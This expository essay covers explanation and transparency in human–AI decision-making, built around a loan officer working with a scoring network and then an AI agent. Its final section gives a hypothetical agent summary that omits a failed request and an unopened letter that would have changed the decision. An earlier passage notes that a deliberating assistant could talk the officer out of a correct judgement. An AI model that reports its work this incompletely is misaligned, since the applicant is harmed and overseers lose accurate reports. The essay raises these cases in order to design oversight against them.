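$$W=\log_2\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{default})}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{repayment})}$$

Each fact about a loan applicant can be given a weight, where each +1 doubles the odds of default and each −1 halves them. Suppose 40% of borrowers who defaulted had missed payments when they applied, compared with 10% of those who repaid. Missed payments then multiply the odds of default by 4, so they have a weight of +2. If 10% of defaulters and 20% of repayers had been in the same job for six years, that fact halves the odds and has a weight of −1. If the two facts are independent among defaulters and among repayers, an applicant with both has a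 total of +1, which means twice the odds of an applicant about whom the bank knows neither.

In two experiments, people who used evidence in this way made more accurate decisions and overrelied less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they underrelied slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compares the same three approaches, and the evidence-based one improved decisions without taking people longer. If that result holds elsewhere, this design avoids the main drawback of forcing people to wait.

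It has other drawbacks, however. Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* concentrated more on the evidence provided and less on their own background knowledge. This helps when the evidence is complete. But if a customer missed payments by agreement with the bank, the officer's own knowledge may be the only protection against a mistake, and a tidy list of evidence could make the officer less likely to use that knowledge. An officer who sees the weights can also add them up, and the total amounts to a recommendation.

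*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* tests a version in which the evidence appears only if the decision-maker asks for it. This gives people more control, but it relies on them being curious enough to ask, and the participants who had to request advice on faces usually didn't.

### Telling people where the system is weak

A warning about a system's weaknesses can help people decide when to overrule the system. Developers can look for these weaknesses by training a small decision tree on the system's past mistakes. The tree might show, for instance, that the system fails mostly on seasonal workers.

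Suppose 10 of the hundred past loans went to seasonal workers. The network was right about 3 of these and 77 of the other 90, while the officer working alone was right about 7 and 63. Compare three ways of responding to a warning about seasonal workers:

| Officer's response | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the warning and always follows the network | 80 |
| Overrules the network only on seasonal workers | 84 |
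| Loses faith in the network and decides everything alone | 70 |

The warning leads to four more right answers if the officer applies it only to seasonal workers, but ten fewer if it makes the officer stop relying on the network altogether.

One experiment supports the more hopeful outcome. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that people and AI performed better together when people learned about the AI's weaknesses. The task required an operator to keep controlling a changing process, so the result may not carry over to loan files that an officer reads one at a time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this kind of guidance should be especially useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. If the officer were no better than the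 network at judging seasonal workers, a warning would only give the officer a reason to doubt the network's advice, without a better judgement to replace it.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise would help people estimate an AI system's performance and rely on it appropriately, but the results didn't support its hypotheses. The paper warns that people who learn about a system's weaknesses may stick to that first impression, underestimate the system, overestimate themselves, and reject good advice. A bank should therefore word its warning narrowly and say in the same sentence where the network does well.

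### Changing what people are paid for

Making explanations cheaper to check is one way of getting people to check them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, changed the reward for independent work instead. In their model, a person either accepts the advice or works out the case alone. Let $P_A$ be the chance that the advice is right and $P_H$ the chance that the person would be right alone. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working out the case costs $\lambda$ in effort. A person who wants the best return accepts the advice if

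$$P_A\ge P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 2, the fraction is 0.2. An officer who would be right 80% of the time will then accept advice that is right only 60% of the time, even if the officer knows both figures. Better explanations of the advice wouldn't solve this problem, because the officer isn't misjudging either figure.

A bonus $\theta$ for right answers that people work out themselves removes the distortion if $\theta=\lambda/P_H$, which is 2.5 in this example. To test this, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. A third earned 6 pence per right answer. Another third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they solved the picture themselves. The rest earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 more if they solved the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was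 low.

| | No bonus | Bonus everywhere | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Advice accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Pay changed behaviour a great deal, but it is much less certain that it improved accuracy. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was one point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, chance could normally produce a difference that small quite easily, although the difference was highly significant in the researchers' weighted analysis. The seven-point gain on pictures where people are better than the AI is more promising, and it occurred where the theory predicts it.

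Both bonuses also made people accept less advice on pictures where the AI was better than they were. When the bonus was available everywhere, many people chose to solve a picture and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some of them may have honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants admitted doing it for the money.

The targeted bonus increased mental effort, and people completed fewer pictures. They got roughly 15 right answers each in the five minutes (pictures completed multiplied by accuracy), compared with 16 for people without a bonus. A bank may accept slower work if each mistake is expensive, but someone sorting a large volume of routine cases may not.

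Lenders would find it hard to pay loan officers this way. Holstein and colleagues point out that bonuses for correct decisions are hard to use when outcomes take a long time to appear or employees have fixed salaries, and both are usual in lending. The targeted bonus also works only if the network is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If the network was confident but wrong, as the language model was in the LSAT experiment, an officer would get no bonus for catching the mistake.

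### Discussion and opposing arguments

A discussion can focus on the point where the user and the system disagree. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) presents an assistant based on a language model that identifies and discusses differences between its view and the user's, and can change its own suggestion. An exploratory study of graduate admissions decisions suggested that the assistant could improve accuracy and help people rely on it more appropriately, but the design needs a larger experiment before anyone adopts it.

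An assistant that can change its suggestion has an advantage over a fixed explanation. If the officer tells it that a customer missed two payments by agreement, it can take this into account. But it may also give way when the officer is wrong, or talk the officer out of a correct judgement. Evaluators would have to record who changed position and whether the change was right, because the two can also agree on a wrong decision.

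A related design has two systems argue opposite sides, one for approval and one for refusal, while the officer judges between them. Each is meant to expose the other's mistakes. This could work well for claims that the officer can check, such as whether a payment is missing from the statement. It is less promising for facts that are missing from the file, such as the customer's agreement with the bank, because neither system would have access to them. If both systems use the same model, they may also make the same mistake, and neither would point it out. And when an application is plainly good, the system arguing for refusal will still produce a case against it, and a hurried officer might conclude that the decision is close.

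### Two designs for the officer's screen

In the earlier example, the network counts a customer's agreed payment break during parental leave as missed payments. Her income is average and the rest of her file is good, but she scores only 40 points.

With a decide-first design, the officer reads the file and chooses approval. Only then does the recommendation appear:

> You chose approval. The network recommends refusal because of the missed payments in March and April (page 3 of the bank statement). Without them, the application would have scored 60, above the minimum of 50.

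With evidence for and against, there is no recommendation. The officer selects "refusal instead of approval" and sees this:

> For refusal, the applicant made no payments in March and April (bank statement, page 3). Against refusal, the applicant made every other payment on time, including all those since May (pages 1 to 5), and has an average income (payslips).

The two screens meet the six criteria to different degrees:

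| Criterion | Decide first | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Yes: the first choice reveals what the officer expected | Yes, if the question is what speaks for each option |
| Faithful | Yes, for the change it describes | Only if the evidence comes from the model that weighs it |
| Understood | Probably | Probably, though a long list would be harder |
| Bears on a choice | Yes: the officer can still revise the decision | Yes: shows what to check under each option |
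| Can be checked | Yes, by running the application again | Facts, yes; how much they should count, less easily |
| States limits | No | No |

With the decide-first screen, the system no longer has to guess which alternative the officer has in mind, as it did with the earlier explanations. The screen also preserves the officer's initial doubt. An officer who has just judged the file to be good has a reason to wonder about the gap in March and April and to call the customer. But an officer who first chose refusal would see only that the system agrees, and probably wouldn't call.

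The evidence screen might still make that officer hesitate, because a customer who pays reliably, stops for exactly two months and then resumes doesn't look like someone in financial trouble. Faithfulness is harder to judge here, because a language model that merely collects arguments from the file may find good ones that don't describe how any system assesses the risk. This matters less when there is no recommendation to explain, but it would matter a lot if the network's score still influenced the decision elsewhere in the bank.

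Neither design produces a statement of the network's limits. If the bank knows that the network can't tell missed payments from agreed breaks, it should say so on whichever screen it uses. This would give even an officer who favours refusal a specific reason to call the customer.

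## What should an AI agent explain to the people who work with it?

So far the loan officer has had to judge a single recommendation about a file that anyone in the bank could read. An agent does the whole task, from gathering the records to drafting the letter, and the officer might see only the letter. The officer now has to decide whether to give the agent the application, whether to interrupt its work, and whether to accept the result. Reasons given with the letter come too late for the first two decisions. By then the agent may also have done something nobody can undo, such as making a credit enquiry that other lenders can see.

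### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Researchers who study pilots, soldiers and plant operators met this problem long before language models. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, divide the information an operator needs into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
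- Level 2 covers its reasons for those actions and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

At level 1, the loan officer would see that the agent is about to request the applicant's tax record. Level 2 would add that the payslips in the file are too old to use. Level 3 would add that the record should arrive tomorrow, with a one in ten chance that the tax office rejects the request. Only level 2 explains why the agent chose this action rather than another, so on this view reasons are just one part of what an operator needs. Chen and colleagues add that an operator may not need every level, since someone short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, because an operator who learns that an agent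 is unreliable should trust it less.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels on people who gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. In three missions out of eight the agent was wrong, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Every participant worked with three versions of the display, each containing more than the one before:

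| Added to the display | Change in correct use of the agent's plan | Change in correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Workload and response times did not increase. This is an unusually good result, since explanations in many other experiments made people accept more advice of every kind. The reason may be that the agent's mistakes came from information it lacked. An operator who has that information can see from a list of what the agent considered that it was left out. A loan officer who knew about a customer's agreed payment break would be in the same position.

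Later experiments have found less evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, they also saw how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. This information made them accept more good advice, decide faster and report less workload. They rejected no more bad advice than without it, even though the screen showed what the system had left out. For instance, if it had left out rain, its chart had no rain symbol.

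The students did become better at telling good advice from bad, because they accepted more of the good without accepting measurably more of the bad. But they also became more inclined to agree with the system in general, and the paper cites an earlier experiment in which transparency made people reject less bad advice. Telling the students whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident had no overall benefit. When its confidence was low, they followed less of its bad advice, but also less of its good advice.

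Some people also benefit more from this information than others. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that the information improved decisions only among participants who scored higher on a measure of attention. Letting operators choose how much to see doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators were no more accurate when they could choose than with a fixed setting.

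Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a favourable trend for transparency when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work. Only two of the experiments found an increase in workload. However, twelve of the 17 used students or other laypeople, and some had as few as ten participants. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

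The review's closest parallels to a bank's agent are experiments with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. When automation ran individual components and the displays showed what it was doing, the operators responded faster to disturbances and noticed more of them. In another experiment, where an agent started up the whole plant by itself, extra displays of its activities brought no clear benefit, and the operators detected fewer irregularities and checked less. This is only one experiment, but it fits a general difficulty van de Merwe and colleagues describe, which is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it needs help.

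The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee of American experts with military uses in mind, distinguishes a live view of what a system is doing from an explanation of what it has done. The committee thought that people under time pressure would have to decide from the live view, and that explanations would mainly help them understand the system for next time. A loan officer usually has time to read an explanation before signing, but an officer who supervises ten agents at once may not.

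In 2022, the committee could not say which information is most valuable to show in real time, or how best to convey a system's confidence. Experts also disagreed about when to give information. Some wanted more live information, because people's understanding of a system soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. Others expected busy operators to be unable to take it in, and preferred briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards.

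The committee also asked for research on how to tell people quickly that a system has changed. This is important for agents based on language models, because a developer can replace the model overnight. An officer who has learned over several months that the agent misreads seasonal income might keep correcting for that fault after it has gone, and miss a new one.

### When the agent's plan looks wrong

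People often want an explanation because an agent does something they would not have done. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, attribute this to a difference between two pictures of the task. They call the agent's picture $\mathcal M^R$. It contains the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The person's idea of that picture is $\mathcal M^H$. If $C(\pi,\mathcal M)$ is the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $\mathcal M$, and $C^*_{\mathcal M}$ the cost of the cheapest plan in that model, then the agent's plan $\pi^*$ is puzzling when

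$$C(\pi^*,\mathcal M^R)=C^*_{\mathcal M^R}\quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi^*,\mathcal M^H)>C^*_{\mathcal M^H}$$

In other words, the plan is the best one in the agent's model, but the person can think of a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections $\mathcal E$ that turns the person's model into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal M}$ in which the plan is the best available. Every correction must agree with the agent's own model, so the agent can't win the person over with invented facts. Of all the sets that work, the agent should give the smallest:

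$$\min_{\mathcal E}\,|\mathcal E|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal M})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal M}}$$

Suppose the bank's agent has to confirm an applicant's income, and the cost of a plan is the number of minutes it takes.

| Way of confirming income | Agent's model | Officer's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payslips in the file | Impossible: out of date | 1 |
| Telephone the employer | 60: office closed for lunch | 3 |
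| Request the tax record | 5 | 5 |
| Write to the applicant by email | 30 | 20 |

The agent requests the tax record, and the officer wonders why it didn't read the payslips. If it explains only that the payslips are out of date, the officer will wonder why it didn't telephone the employer. If it explains only that the employer's office is closed, the officer will still think the payslips are quicker. Given both facts, the officer will also see the tax record as the fastest option, so the smallest explanation consists of these two. The officer is also wrong about the email, but correcting that would only make the explanation longer. An explanation limited to the steps in the plan would tell the officer nothing new, because the officer and the agent already agree about the tax record. The agent needs to explain why it rejected the other options, much as one would expect from Lipton's theory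 of contrast.

The smallest explanation can fail when the person learns more. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, and tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically. Someone who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, and it is enough to tell them that the robot can't drive with its arm out. But if they later hear that the robot must also lower its body, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't see any step that lowers it. Telling them at the start that tucking in the arm also lowers the body would have prevented this. The longer explanation is probably worth giving to an officer who will work with the same agent for months.

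The theory assumes that the agent knows what the person believes and that the person can find the best plan as reliably as a computer. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the first assumption. In its method, the robot adjusts its proposals based on why its plan would fail in the person's model.

A more serious limitation is that the agent may have the facts wrong. If it misread the date on the payslips, "the payslips are out of date" would be a faithful explanation, but it would lead the officer to approve a needless request. Even then, the method helps because it names the facts the choice depends on, so the officer can check the date in the file. Chakraborti and colleagues also let the person dispute a correction and have the agent's model changed instead.

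In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search of a damaged building. They first asked people to play the robot and explain its route to a teammate with an outdated map. People who could explain as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those told to use as little information as possible mostly found the smallest set of differences needed to explain the route. Many thought such corrections were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient. Some also compared the route with others the teammate might have expected.

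In a second study, 27 people with outdated maps judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. After an explanation, they were usually right. This shows that people understand explanations of this kind. The study didn't test whether they can use them to catch a mistaken agent, because every route was workable and every correction was true.

An agent can also avoid the need to explain by doing what the person expects. In the same study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5, and explaining them took an average of 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Plans that matched the map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan matched their map, perhaps because they lost more points for a wrong judgement than for asking.

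### Deciding when to delegate

In these experiments people saw a plan before anything happened, whereas an officer who delegates a decision commits to it without seeing what the agent will do. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both situations in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 agents built on language models. Each team picked two agents for a game. In one type of round, an agent could answer for the team without consulting anyone, and the team could lose points if the answer was wrong. The team could only control the agent by muting it for the rest of the game. One team muted its agent immediately after it mistook a question about Christ for one about Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence.

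Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an agent at the best moment in only 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. The early decisions were the larger errors, coming almost ten questions too soon in a game of 20. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams therefore delegated mainly by track record, which people need when there is no answer to look at yet, even though it does not explain any answer. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users an agent's successes and failures by subject. The loan officer would then see separate figures for salaried and seasonal workers instead of one overall score.

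In the other type of round, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

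This is clear synergy, which most experiments on AI advice have failed to find. The conditions favoured it, because the organisers wanted questions that neither side could easily answer alone, and the players were experts who could repeatedly observe how their agents performed. The players also improved with practice, especially at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed. Part of the gain may have come from discussing the question a second time, since no team reconsidered its answers without AI for comparison. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and players would have less to add to a much stronger model's answers.

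The explanations played a modest part, judging by what the players said. An annotator who watched the recordings found that teams revising an answer cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in 4.4%, though players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them. Agreement with an agent could also mislead a team. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

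Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. Signs of a real understanding of the question were a better guide to whether the answer was right. References to specific evidence were among the best predictors of both players' choices and correct answers, and teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues. These are correlations, because the explanations were not assigned at random, but they suggest that an agent should point to the page or payment that supports a claim.

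### Approving the plan first

An agent can ask for approval before it acts, which protects people against irreversible steps. In the experiments with unmanned vehicles, operators likewise accepted or rejected plans in advance. The results suggest that people approve good plans more readily when they see the reasons, and that they catch bad ones mainly when they know something the agent doesn't. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This casts some doubt on the proposal to show people evidence without a recommendation, although choosing quickly between vehicles is a different task from reading a loan file.

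Operators in the vehicle experiments chose between finished plans, one of which was right. An officer might prefer to edit the plan, for example by adding "ask the lender whether the customer had a payment break". The officer would then be explaining something to the agent. The National Academies committee thought this was a promising and neglected way to guide an agent, but experiments in which people choose between finished plans can't show whether their edits usually improve a plan.

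Approval also covers only what the agent intends to do. If an agent carries out each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, it will complete all 20 correctly only about 82% of the time, however good the plan was. And many plans depend on facts the agent hasn't discovered yet. An officer who approves "check the applicant's debts" hasn't approved the agent's later decision to ignore one of them. The agent should therefore ask for approval again when it departs from the plan or is about to do something irreversible. If it asked at every step, the officer would have to approve 20 steps for each application and would probably stop reading them.

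### Can the agent's summary replace a record of its work?

At the end of a long task, an agent can write a summary for the officer. The software that runs the agent can also keep a record of each action as it happens, without involving the language model. In the case of the customer on parental leave, the summary might read:

> I reviewed the applicant's accounts and found no loan payments in March and April. I recommend refusal.

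The record might contain these entries among forty others:

> I opened the current account and found no loan payments in March and April. I requested the savings account, but the request timed out. I searched the letters from the lender and found one headed "Your payment break", but I did not open it.

The summary is plausible, and the officer could confirm the missing payments from the bank statement. But the summary omits the unopened letter, which would have changed the officer's decision, and "reviewed the applicant's accounts" does not disclose the failed request. Like other stated reasons, a summary may leave out what mattered, and there is more to omit because it covers many steps instead of a single answer.

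The record is better evidence of what the agent did, provided the agent can't alter it, but it is a poor explanation. It shows that the agent didn't open the letter but not why, and few officers will read forty entries for every application. Rosenfeld and Richardson make a similar point about early agents that printed their raw reasoning for the user. Other researchers had called this output "naïve explanations", and Rosenfeld and Richardson consider it more suitable for debugging than for other purposes.

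A summary therefore can't replace the record, but it can help the officer find things in it. Each claim in the summary should link to the entry that supports it, so the officer can check "no loan payments" with one click. Links don't reveal omissions, so the software should compile a separate list of failed requests, unopened documents and departures from the approved plan. The officer would then see the letter about the payment break even though it isn't in the summary. The software can't detect whether the agent misread a document it opened, so the officer can find such errors only by reading the document.

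The bank can also compare a random sample of summaries with the full records. If the agent leaves out something important in 5% of its summaries, a careful check of 60 cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such summary, since $1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$. The bank could use the results to judge how far to trust the agent's summaries in general, but the officer still needs the list of what the agent skipped before signing a refusal, because the summary on the screen may be incomplete.
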